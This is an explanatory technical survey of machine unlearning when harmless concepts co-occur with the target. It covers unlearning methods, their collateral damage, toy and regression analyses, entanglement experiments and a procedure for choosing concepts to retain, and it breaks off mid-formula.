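# Machine unlearning and co-occurring concepts: mistaken coupling, its errors and how to detect them

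## What unlearning is and what goes wrong when two concepts occur together

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked some specified data, knowledge or concept. Developers usually do this with a short round of further training, because retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted material would cost too much. It is hard to remove one thing without changing the rest.

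Unlearning can fail in this way in Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that turns text prompts into images. If a developer trains it to forget nudity, the prompt "A nude person" should no longer produce a nude image, but "A person" should still produce a person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, tried several recent erasure methods and found that the resulting models often failed on the second prompt. Some did not produce a person, and one produced figures so degraded that a viewer could barely recognise them. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the training images, in which people and nudity commonly appear together. They do not count how often this happens, but the claim is hard to doubt for this pair. Here nudity is the *target concept*, which the developer wants to remove, and *person* is a *co-occurring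 concept*, a harmless one that often appears with the target and should be kept.

### Why developers unlearn models

Privacy was the first reason for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a file from a server doesn't remove it from a model that has already memorised it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models can output social security numbers from their training text. They can also reproduce copyrighted novels, and an assistant that knows enough biology could help someone overcome an obstacle to making a biological weapon. For image generators, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) lists sexually explicit pictures and the imitation of living artists' styles as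 concerns.

A deletion request lists particular documents, but a request to remove a concept such as nudity can't, because the model may have learned the concept from a large and unknown part of its training set. This difference matters a good deal when deciding what the model should have lost.

### The standard methods

An unlearning run normally works with two collections of examples. The *forget set*, $D_f$, holds the examples that the developer uses to train the target out. The *retain set*, $D_r$, holds examples that keep other knowledge in place. In the textbook definition $D_r$ is all the training data outside the forget set, though a real run may use only a sample. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the usual objective as a loss in two parts:

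$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{(x^f,y^f)\sim D_f}\big[\ell(y^f\mid x^f;\theta)\big]+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x^r,y^r)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y^r\mid x^r;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from a chosen target, which is $y^f$ on forget examples and $y^r$ on retain examples. The weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set how much forgetting counts relative to retention. The formula has no separate term for a co-occurring concept, so the second term protects such a concept only to the extent that the retain examples involve it. Methods differ mostly in the first term.

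*Gradient ascent* is the simplest choice. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error, while gradient ascent raises it on the forget set to try to reverse the original learning. But the error has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple classifier, an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the parameters at a constant rate, so they never settle. When they ran gradient ascent alone on a language model, its performance on other tasks soon dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

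Their alternative, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), treats each forget example as an answer that the model should disprefer relative to its own earlier self:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $r$ compares the probability that the model in training gives to the unwanted answer with the probability that the frozen original gives it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks towards 0 as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely, so examples the model has already forgotten have little further effect on training. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the weight approaches 1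 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors, NPO-based methods gave reasonable results when forgetting half the data or more, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes a language model's *representations*, the vectors of activations that encode each token (a word or piece of a word). RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, tokens from the forget set produce a fixed random vector scaled by a constant, while tokens from the retain set keep their original representations. Later layers then receive something close to noise wherever the forgotten subject comes up.

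Unlearning in image generators is usually called *concept erasure*, and much of it descends from Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), developed by Gandikota and colleagues. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), the ESD loss is still a central building block of later methods. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting the noise in the current image and removing some of it. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and tunes a second copy. For the same noisy image, the frozen copy makes one prediction with the concept's name as the prompt and another with an empty prompt. The difference between the two is roughly what the concept adds. ESD trains the second copy so that, when prompted with the concept's name, it predicts what the frozen copy predicts for the empty prompt, minus a multiple of that difference. Using the name in a prompt then steers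 the picture away from the concept. This training requires only the concept's name and no collected images.

The ESD loss has no retain term, and *CRCE* (2025) describes this disregard of other concepts as the loss's key limitation. Gandikota and colleagues report on their project page that erasing something as broad as a whole class of objects can force a trade-off between erasing it completely and leaving other concepts intact. Some later methods add a retain loss, but this does not guarantee that other concepts are preserved. AdvUnlearn has a retain loss and was still among the methods that lost the person along with the nudity.

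### When a coupling is a mistake

People use "related concepts" for at least three different relations. The differences matter because the same loss can be an error under one relation and proper under another.

Two concepts can be related because they often occur together, as jockeys and horses do in photographs, or because they are similar in meaning or appearance, as zebras and horses are. Either relation can exist without the other. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) takes "horse" as its erasure target and finds problems involving both. Some methods stopped the model from drawing horses on request, but it still drew them when the prompt named only the surroundings (jockey, saddle, racetrack). Other methods prevented this but visibly damaged the model's images of donkeys and zebras. The paper discusses both effects as entanglement, meaning that two bodies of knowledge share parameters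 or directions in the model's representations. That may correctly describe the mechanism, but co-occurrence and similarity are different cases when judging an unlearning run.

The third relation is logical dependence. If a model is meant to forget a woman's date of birth but still states that she turned forty on 3 May 2020, anyone can work out the date. Unlearning her date of birth therefore also requires removing the fact about her fortieth birthday.

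A coupling is plainly mistaken only when two concepts merely occur together. Stars appear in famous Van Gogh paintings, but a request to remove his style gives no reason to remove stars. The case is less clear when the concepts are similar. If a model draws horses and donkeys with largely the same learned features, there may be no sharp boundary between the two, and removing horses could unavoidably make donkeys slightly worse. A developer will want to reduce that damage, but it does not show that the coupling was mistaken.

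Counting how often two concepts appear together does not distinguish these relations. Kim and colleagues sort the words that occur with a target into benign ones, which should stay, and harmful ones, which should go. For nudity, "person" is benign and "naked" is harmful. For Van Gogh, "stars" is benign and "Vincent" is harmful. The harmful words in these examples are near-synonyms or other names for the target. In the opening example, a picture of a nude person is necessarily a picture of a person, but most people in pictures are dressed, so removing nudity does not require removing people.

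### Three errors

The most visible error is *loss of the co-occurring concept*, in which the harmless concept disappears with the target. For example, after a developer erases Van Gogh from an image generator, a request for a night sky full of stars can produce a sky without stars. Kim and colleagues found this kind of failure for stars, and for fresh water after erasing the tench, a freshwater fish.

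In *disruption by the forgotten term*, the model keeps the harmless knowledge but fails when an unrelated question mentions the target. Suppose a developer has trained a language model to forget dangerous virology. A user writes that a virus kept three of twelve colleagues at home and asks how many came to work. The model gets this subtraction wrong, though it would get it right if "a virus" were replaced with "a train strike". This example is invented, but Dang and colleagues report that a single token from the forget set can be enough to make an unlearned model misbehave, even in an ordinary question with no hostile intent.

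In the last error, *forgetting the wrong attribute*, unlearning removes something correlated with the target and leaves the target itself in place. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers trained on pictures in which waterbirds nearly always appear in front of water. When a developer applies unlearning to the class "waterbird", such a classifier mainly loses its reliance on the water. It can then become *better* at recognising waterbirds on land, the opposite of what the developer intended.

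Evaluators can also miss these errors. Questions that never mention the target won't reveal disruption caused by the forgotten term, and checking only whether harmless material survives won't reveal that the target is still there.

### Couplings that training left behind and couplings that unlearning creates

The waterbird classifier had learned to treat water as a sign of a waterbird before any unlearning took place. Its training data contained a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link that a model uses although neither thing is evidence for the other in the task at hand. Unlearning then acted on that link. Some researchers instead use unlearning to remove spurious correlations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts predictions that rest on a picture's context into the forget set and predictions that rest on the object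 itself into the retain set, then applies objectives such as gradient ascent and NPO.

Disruption by the forgotten term has a different cause. Before unlearning, the word "virus" did not impair the language model's arithmetic. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning itself causes the disruption by training the model to produce a disturbed internal state wherever forget-set words appear.

A developer can often tell which case applies by running the same test on the original model. A biased classifier already does worse on birds against the wrong background before any unlearning. The language model answers the subtraction question correctly until it undergoes unlearning. The case where unlearning nudity also removes the person falls somewhere between these. The original Stable Diffusion has no visible fault, since it draws people from the prompt "A person", but Kim and colleagues suspect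 that its text encoder already stored the two concepts in overlapping regions, which would have caused no harm until unlearning.

### What the model ought to lose

So far "damage" has meant any loss of harmless material, which is too broad. Suppose a man has his private letters deleted from the training data, and they were the only documents that mentioned that his village bakery closed in 1987. A model trained from scratch without the letters would also lack this harmless fact, so losing it should not count as damage caused by the unlearning method.

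The model in that thought experiment is the *retrained reference*: a model trained from scratch without the forget set, which serves as the standard for what should change. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use it to define *collateral forgetting* as loss on material outside the forget set that the retrained reference would not show. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on some harmless material, the total drop splits in two:

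$$a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}=\left(a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{retrained}}\right)+\left(a_{\text{retrained}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}\right)$$

The first bracket is legitimate loss and the second is collateral forgetting. Suppose the original model answers 90% of some questions correctly, the retrained one 80% and the unlearned one 60%. The unlearning method caused 20 of the 30 points lost.

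Many studies compare the unlearned model only with the original, which gives a figure like the 30 above. For example, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures how far a language model's wording drifts from that of the original, and finds the largest drift on the retain examples closest to the forget set. Probably little of this drift is legitimate, since a retrained model would still have seen those examples, but a comparison with the original alone can't confirm that. Dolgova and Stich do compare against a retrained model, using image classifiers small enough to train twice.

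For a large image generator, the reference takes a lot of compute to train and is imprecise. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is about the closest there is to one for nudity. It was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota and colleagues. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts for inappropriate images, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. It also became worse at generating people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the filter had sharply cut the number of people in the data, and users had to work harder to get comparable pictures of them.

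The comparison does not show that removing nudity inevitably weakens *person*, because version 2 also had a new text encoder and the filter had removed harmless pictures by mistake. Stability AI then made the filter less aggressive, while still removing adult content, trained the model further and reported much better images of people. Deleting every nude from the training data may legitimately make a model somewhat worse at drawing human bodies, but it would not explain a model that cannot draw a person at all, since the pictures of clothed people would have remained.

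## Why training against one concept changes another

The loss of a harmless concept also occurs in a model with only three weights, where the arithmetic can be done by hand.

### An illustration with three weights

In this invented example, a model has one input for the target concept, one for the co-occurring concept and one for an unrelated concept. Each input is 1 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start at (1, 1, 1), so each concept that is present adds 1 to the output.

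The developer has one forget example, (1, 1, 0), in which the target and the harmless concept appear together, and trains the model to output 0 for it instead of 2. At each step, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The first two inputs are both 1, so their weights fall by the same amount, while the third input is 0, so its weight doesn't change. Training ends with the weights at (0, 0, 1). This removes the harmless concept along with the target, so the input (0, 1, 0), which used to give 1, now gives 0.

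Nothing in the forget example indicates which of the two concepts the developer objects to. If the developer had an example of the target alone, (1, 0, 0), training it towards 0 would lower only the first weight and end at (0, 1, 1), which is clean removal. Co-occurrence does harm here because it makes such examples scarce, and for nudity and people none exist. The number of times the two concepts appeared together in the original training data isn't part of the calculation, and it matters only because it affects which examples the developer can find.

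Adding a retain example with the harmless concept alone, (0, 1, 0), and output 1 restores that concept but gives the target a negative weight. The second weight must now be 1 and the first two must sum to 0, so the first must be −1, and training ends at (−1, 1, 1). The model gives the requested output on both training examples, but the target now subtracts 1 from the output when it should contribute nothing. For example, the target together with the third concept, (1, 0, 1), gives 0, where clean removal would give 1. This resembles the disruption that forgotten terms cause in language models, although Dang and colleagues explain that disruption differently, with forgotten words acting as backdoor triggers.

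The target of 0 for the forget example was wrong, because after clean removal the example would still contain the harmless concept, which contributes 1 by itself. If the developer changes the target to 1 and keeps the retain example, the weights end at (0, 1, 1). The retain example is still necessary because without it the first two weights would share the reduction and end at one half each.

| Input | Original (1, 1, 1) | Forget example to 0: (0, 0, 1) | Same, plus retain example: (−1, 1, 1) | Forget example to 1, plus retain example: (0, 1, 1) |
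|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and harmless concept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless concept alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Target and third concept | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The retrained reference would also output 1. Suppose the original training data were the forget example and one example each of the harmless and third concepts alone. A model that starts with zero weights and trains only on the last two examples would end with weights (0, 1, 1). Finding the right replacement output is much harder in a real model, because nobody can read the harmless concept's share directly from the weights.

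In this model, continuing to train on harmless data without training against the forget example does not make the target fade. The input (0, 1, 0) already gives 1, so the error is zero and no weight changes. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) similarly proves that in linear regression, a model fine-tuned on the retained data still fits the forget data perfectly, even when the two sets share features.

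Trained networks also seem to develop something like the negative weight. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) measures how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the target knowledge, before and after unlearning. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the positive contributions should shrink. The paper finds that unlearning methods tend instead to produce neurons that lower the target's probability, and it hypothesises that the neurons carrying the original knowledge stay intact. This supports the idea that unlearning hides the target by subtraction, but the evidence concerns the target's own output, so it doesn't establish that the subtraction damages other concepts, as it does in the illustration.

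### The same effect in regression models

The illustration depends on convenient numbers, but Dolgova and Stich prove more general results for two simple kinds of model.

They begin with gradient ascent in linear regression. The training set has $n$ examples, and the developer wants to remove one of them, with features $x_f$ and label $y_f$. Starting from the least-squares fit, the developer takes $T$ steps of gradient ascent on the squared error of that example, with learning rate $\eta$, and arrives at parameters $\theta_T$. For any retained example $(x_q,y_q)$, the proposition gives the extra error relative to retraining:

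$$E_q(\theta_T)-E_q(\theta_{\text{retrain}})=c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2+O_p(1/n)$$

$$c=\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2$$

Here $E_q(\theta)$ is the squared error that parameters $\theta$ give on the retained example, averaged over the random noise in the labels with the features held fixed, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that noise. The inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ measures how far the two examples point in the same direction, and it is the only part of the main term that depends on the choice of retained example. If the retained example is at right angles to the forget example, the inner product is zero and the main term contributes no damage. The last term is a remainder that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the training set grows.

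The factor $c$ grows quickly because each step of gradient ascent increases the error that determines the size of the next step. Each step multiplies the model's error on the forget example by $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. It also shifts the error on every other example by $2\eta\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ times the current error on the forget example. With a forget example of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, $c$ is about 2.5 after 10 steps and about 33 after 20, so doubling the number of steps does about 13 times as much damage to the same neighbouring examples.

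Retraining without the removed example would cause almost none of this damage, because removing one example from a large training set barely changes a least-squares fit. In the proof, the difference between the original and retrained models' errors shrinks like $1/n^2$.

The proposition assumes more examples than features, normally distributed features, a truly linear relation with independent noise, and no retain loss. The noise is necessary because gradient ascent can only amplify an existing error. The three-weight model fits its forget example exactly, so gradient ascent on that example would change nothing.

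The result for random labels is closer to the illustration. Logistic regression computes a linear score called the *logit* and converts it to a probability, with a logit of 0 corresponding to 50%. In random-label unlearning, the developer replaces the labels of the forget examples with fresh coin flips at every step and trains on those. The developer may also use weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. For a retained example $x_q$, the difference from the retrained model is exactly

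$$\langle\theta_T,x_q\rangle-\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},x_q\rangle=(\Gamma-1)\,z_0^{(q)}+\alpha_q^\top\big(z_T^{(F)}-\Gamma\,z_0^{(F)}\big)$$

Here $z_0^{(q)}$ is the original model's logit on the retained example, and $z_0^{(F)}$ and $z_T^{(F)}$ are the vectors of logits on the forget examples before and after unlearning. Weight decay scales the original parameters by $\Gamma$, the product of the factors $1-\eta_t\lambda$ over all steps, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The first term on the right is therefore general shrinkage that does not depend on the forget set.

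The coefficients $\alpha_q$ carry the damage from the forget set to the retained example. They are the best approximation of $x_q$ as a weighted sum of forget examples:

$$\alpha_q=(X_FX_F^\top)^{-1}X_Fx_q$$

where the rows of $X_F$ are the forget examples. With a single forget example, this is just $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle/\langle x_f,x_f\rangle$.

Without weight decay, $\Gamma=1$ and the fading term disappears, which makes the formula easy to try on the three-weight model. For the harmless concept alone, $\alpha_q$ is 1/2. Coin flips average to a probability of 50%, or a logit of 0, so suppose unlearning takes the forget example's logit from 2 to 0. The harmless concept's logit then changes by half of −2, from 1 to 0, as before. For the third concept, $\alpha_q$ is 0, so its logit stays the same.

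This result assumes that there are at least as many features as examples, that no example is a combination of the others, and that the original and retrained models both fit their training logits perfectly. These assumptions make the two models agree on retained training examples, so legitimate loss there is zero. The formula also takes the final forget logits as given, so it describes how a change on the forget set spreads but doesn't predict how large that change will be.

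When weight decay is weak and training is short, the forget-set term dominates and the damage stays local. This is the usual case in practice, since Dolgova and Stich point out that developers usually stop random-label unlearning after a few epochs. If training with weight decay continues to convergence, under standard conditions on the step sizes, every logit goes to 0 on average and the model's predictions are no better than chance on any example. Outcomes can also vary more for retained examples with a large component along the forget examples, because the same coefficients pass on the randomness of the coin flips.

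Adding the whole retain set to the training brings back the problem with the negative weight. Dolgova and Stich show that, as weight decay goes to zero, such training restores agreement with the retrained model on every retained training example. Other inputs can still be wrong. Write an input as a combination of retained and forget examples, $x_q=X_R^\top v_R+X_F^\top v_F$. If the retrained model is the smallest set of weights that fits the retained data, the logit on this input ends up at

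$$\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},x_q\rangle-\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}},X_F^\top v_F\rangle$$

The subtracted term is the retrained model's logit on the forget part of the input. In the illustration, where the retain set also includes the third concept, the input (1, 0, 1) equals the forget example minus the harmless concept plus the third concept. The retrained model gives 1 for the whole input and 1 for the forget example, so the unlearned model gives 0. A developer who checked only the retained training examples would see a perfect score.

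The same local pattern appears in real classifiers, which aren't linear. Dolgova and Stich made a ResNet-56 classifier unlearn half of the "couch" images in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 98.6% on all retained images and 66.6% on the retained couches, compared with 99.9% and 99.7% for the retrained model. With random labels, the gap from the retrained model was about 5 points overall and 11 on the retained couches. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) also identifies the retained examples most strongly correlated with the forget set as particularly vulnerable.

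None of this separates the effect of co-occurrence from that of resemblance. The retained couches resemble the deleted couches, but the two don't appear together in pictures. The formulas include only the overlap between two feature vectors, whatever its source. The vectors for a dressed person and a nude person overlap because both pictures contain a person, and those for a donkey and a horse overlap because the animals look alike. The propositions predict damage in both cases.

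### Ordinary words in a forget document

A forget example for a language model is a sequence of tokens, and the usual forget loss sums a contribution from every token. *What Should LLMs Forget* gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*". Only "Carrie" reveals the fact, but training against the sentence also lowers the probabilities of "published", "novel" and "is".

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that this indiscriminate penalty causes the general collapse that unlearning sometimes produces. Their tool, UNPACT, measures how much each token of a question contributes to the model's answer by removing the token and seeing what changes:

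$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus\{x_i\},y)$$

$LP(x,y)$ is the average log probability per token that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the question $x$. A positive $C$ means the token $x_i$ made the answer more likely. The measurement needs no access to the model's internals, so a researcher can compare the same question before and after unlearning.

The experiments covered three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six unlearning methods, including RMU and versions of gradient ascent and NPO with a retain loss. The forget texts were BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and biosecurity material. For news questions that a model still answered correctly after unlearning, the words in the question that most influenced its answer were largely the same as before in 69.6% of cases, averaged over the methods, compared with 35.4% for questions it had forgotten. The difference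 was much smaller for biosecurity, at 24.3% against 18.0%, possibly because those questions are multiple-choice.

One collapsed model was asked "When did Samuel Paty get killed?" and produced nonsense. Only the name and "killed" relate to the forgotten fact, but the model no longer responded to any of the words, including "when", "did" and "get". Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that the loss had damaged the model's use of common words, which it needs for everything else. This is plausible, but it rests on examples of this kind. A proper test would apply the same loss only to the relevant tokens and check whether the damage goes away.

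Several later papers apply the forget loss more heavily to some tokens than to others. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) applies existing forget losses only to tokens above an importance threshold, or weights each token's loss by its importance. It reports better forgetting and better preservation than the whole-sequence versions at three model sizes, on TOFU and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue that a uniform loss can lower a model's usefulness unnecessarily, and they get better results by giving more weight to tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain. These results suggest that the uniform penalty causes some avoidable damage.

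But unlearning may normally damage some words more than others. *What Should LLMs Forget* measured how much a model's predictions changed at each position in an answer, and found that they changed most on the tokens that carry the forgotten fact and much less elsewhere. This is compatible with UNPACT's findings if moderate unlearning has little effect on ordinary words but excessive unlearning damages them too. The collapse that UNPACT examined typically results from training for too many epochs or without a retain loss.

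For co-occurring concepts, content words are a greater worry than function words. A forget document on virology will contain words such as "hospital" and "fever", which carry meaning but are not dangerous knowledge. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a similar case, in which some tokens in a forget example carry information that the retain set shares, so unlearning the whole answer may remove that information.

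Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, offer a criterion that could cover such words. They call a token *forget-specific* if the developer can suppress it without hurting performance on the retain set, and *structural* if not. For a single token $i$ in the forget set, they define the retain conflict as

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\Big[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_f^i(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\Big]$$

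$R(\theta)$ is the retain loss and $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, while $\ell_f^i(\theta)$ is the forget loss on token $i$ and $\ell_f^{\min}$ is the lowest value the forget loss can take. If some setting of the parameters brings both losses close to their minimums, $\kappa_i$ is small and the token is safe to suppress. Computing $\kappa_i$ would require a separate optimisation for every token, so Yüce and colleagues instead learn a weight for each token during unlearning, from the model's own representations. They report better trade-offs between forgetting and retention than earlier token-weighting methods on TOFU and on RWKU, a benchmark about real people and other entities. Using the true token labels in place of learned weights also improved the trade-off substantially.

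The method can also suppress a co-occurring concept, because $\kappa_i$ depends entirely on the retain set. If no retain document involves fevers, a model can stop predicting the word "fever" without worsening $R(\theta)$. The criterion then classifies "fever" as forget-specific, so the method will suppress it along with the virology.

### Separating biology from other knowledge

Entanglement is a long-standing explanation for collateral damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the amount of entanglement while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed.

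The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed a group of adjacent topics, and everything else was the retain set. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Their special training procedure let biology articles update only these reserved parts. It switched them off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated the whole model as usual.

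The six models used this procedure for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their training. The distance between a model's representations of biology articles and retain articles increased with the procedure's share of training, on all three measures of distance. The largest increase was between the 40% and 60% models.

The researchers then unlearned biology from each model using three methods. The first combined ordinary training on the retain set with a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The third was RMU. To compare the models fairly, they measured how much the loss on retain articles had risen by the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

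Under gradient ascent and RMU, this damage to retained performance was about 4 times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinarily trained one. Under weight divergence regularization it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error bars overlapped, so that result is weak. RMU also did very little damage even to the ordinarily trained model, and one of the less separated models did about as well under RMU as the most separated ones.

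The adjacent topics come closest to a co-occurring concept in this experiment. Articles on medicine contain a fair amount of biology, and none of the unlearning methods trained on those articles. Gradient ascent again harmed the ordinary model about 4 times as much as the separated ones. Weight divergence regularization also harmed the ordinary model more, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear ordering.

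This is good evidence that the internal arrangement of a model affects collateral damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have changed other properties besides entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, because the procedure also gathers biology into a few known units, which might itself make unlearning easier. The unlearning methods used no information about where those units were, but this doesn't rule the explanation out.

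All six models in the experiment were trained on the same articles, so biology appeared alongside medicine equally often for each model, and differences in co-occurrence can't explain the differences in damage. The experiment also doesn't establish whether frequent co-occurrence causes a model to share structure between two topics, though Kim and colleagues suspect something similar happens in image generators.

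### Facts that share a text

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the text instead. They fine-tuned three language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as their parents, birthplaces and jobs. They then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts and keep the rest. In one version of the training data, each fact was a separate one-sentence text. In another, a short biography combined all the facts about a person, so facts to forget often appeared next to facts to keep.

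The researchers used gradient ascent and task vectors for unlearning. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget text, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting parameter change from the original model's parameters. Neither method had a retain loss. The forget text was either the original training text or newly written sentences that stated only the target fact.

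They ran each method at a range of strengths and summarised the trade-off in a score. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0.5 means that the target facts and the retained facts disappear at the same relative rate, so the unlearning isn't selective. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 for facts learned from separate sentences, and from 0.45 to 0.61 for facts learned from biographies. Biographies gave the lower score in 15 of 18 comparisons, although the models started with nearly the same knowledge of the facts in both versions. All three exceptions used the original training text as the forget text.

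In one of two further tests, Wu and colleagues kept the biographies but removed everything about 12 people, so that no biography mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13. This rise is hard to interpret because the test also changed which facts were forgotten, and the retained facts were about different people from the forgotten ones as well as in different texts.

In the other, cleaner test, the researchers kept the original list of facts to forget and kept each person's facts together in one text, but replaced the biography with a series of plain sentences, each stating one fact. Scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14, to between 0.57 and 0.69. The rise came from putting target and retained facts in separate sentences, so appearing near each other seems to matter less than being part of the same statement.

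The forget text in this cleaner test stated only the target fact, so the damage to the retained facts can't have come from their appearing in the forget examples, as the damage to the harmless concept did in the three-weight model. The difference must come from how the model had learned the facts. When Wu and colleagues unlearned from the biographies, using the whole biography as the forget text gave better scores than using single-fact sentences, for every model and both methods. The three-weight model would suggest the opposite. Perhaps the original wording is more effective at reaching the stored target facts, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

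Co-occurrence appears to cause damage in two ways. A forget example can contain the harmless concept, and the original training text can have already tied the two concepts together in the model. Wu and colleagues attribute their results to entanglement, but they varied only the text and inferred what happened inside the model. They also worked with facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning. They used no retain loss, so the gap between biographies and separate sentences may be smaller for a developer who also trains on the neighbouring facts during unlearning.

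## Before unlearning: finding the concepts at risk

A retain set protects only the concepts it contains, so before unlearning begins, a developer needs a list of the concepts at risk. The quickest way to get one is to ask a language model. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5 for 200 harmless concepts that frequently co-occur with nudity. The part of its list that they published includes beaches, saunas, yoga, slippers and anklets, but no word for a person.

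They then used GPT-5's list as retained material for STEREO, an erasure method that searches for inputs that still bring the target back and trains against them. When prompted with "A person", the resulting model drew a detectable person 68% of the time. A general list of about 3,000 common English words did slightly better, at 71%. GPT-5's list was therefore no better than a general vocabulary at protecting "person", the concept that this erasure damages, even though the list is reasonable as a description of the world, since people do undress in saunas. The word chosen for a concept also matters. With "figure" as the only retained word the rate was 92%, but with "person" it was 64%.

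### Images: words that match pictures of the target

Kim and colleagues' own method builds the list from pictures of the target that the original model draws. They call the result a *CARE-set*, for "co-occurring associated retained concepts". The procedure needs the target's name, an image generator that can still draw the target, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The steps are:

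1. Generate 500 images of the target, with a prompt such as "A photo of a nude person" or "A photo of a tench".
2. Score every image against every token in CLIP's vocabulary. Keep the 50 best-matching tokens for each image, then keep the 100 tokens that turn up for the most images.
3. Place these 100 tokens on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a technique that puts similar vectors close together, and split the map into six clusters.
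4. Measure how far each token is from the target's name, average the distances within each cluster, and drop the nearest cluster and the farthest one.
5. In the four remaining clusters, prune the tokens that pull their cluster towards the target.

CLIP represents each token as a vector. If $e_t$ is the token's vector and $e_c$ is the vector of the target's name, both written as unit-length columns or rows as the formula requires, the *residual distance* in step 4 is

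$$r(e_t)=\lVert e_t(I-e_ce_c^\top)\rVert_2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula removes the part of the token's vector that points along the target's vector and measures the length of the rest. For vectors of length 1 this equals $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two. A token that points in exactly the target's direction has a residual distance of 0, and a token at right angles to it has a residual distance of 1.

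Kim and colleagues report what happens to several tokens when the target is nudity, but they don't give each token's distance. The cosines below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Token | Invented cosine with "nudity" | Residual distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| naked | 0.90 | 0.44 | Dropped with the nearest cluster |
| stripped | 0.70 | 0.71 | Pruned within its cluster |
| person | 0.60 | 0.80 | Kept |
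| scarlett | 0.30 | 0.95 | Dropped with the farthest cluster |

Step 5 is needed because a cluster can have an acceptable average and still contain a few words like "stripped". For each token $i$ in a cluster of $m$ tokens, the procedure computes $\bar e_{-i}$, the average vector of all the other tokens, and keeps token $i$ only if

$$r(\bar e_{-i})^2<(1+\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r(\bar e_{-j})^2$$

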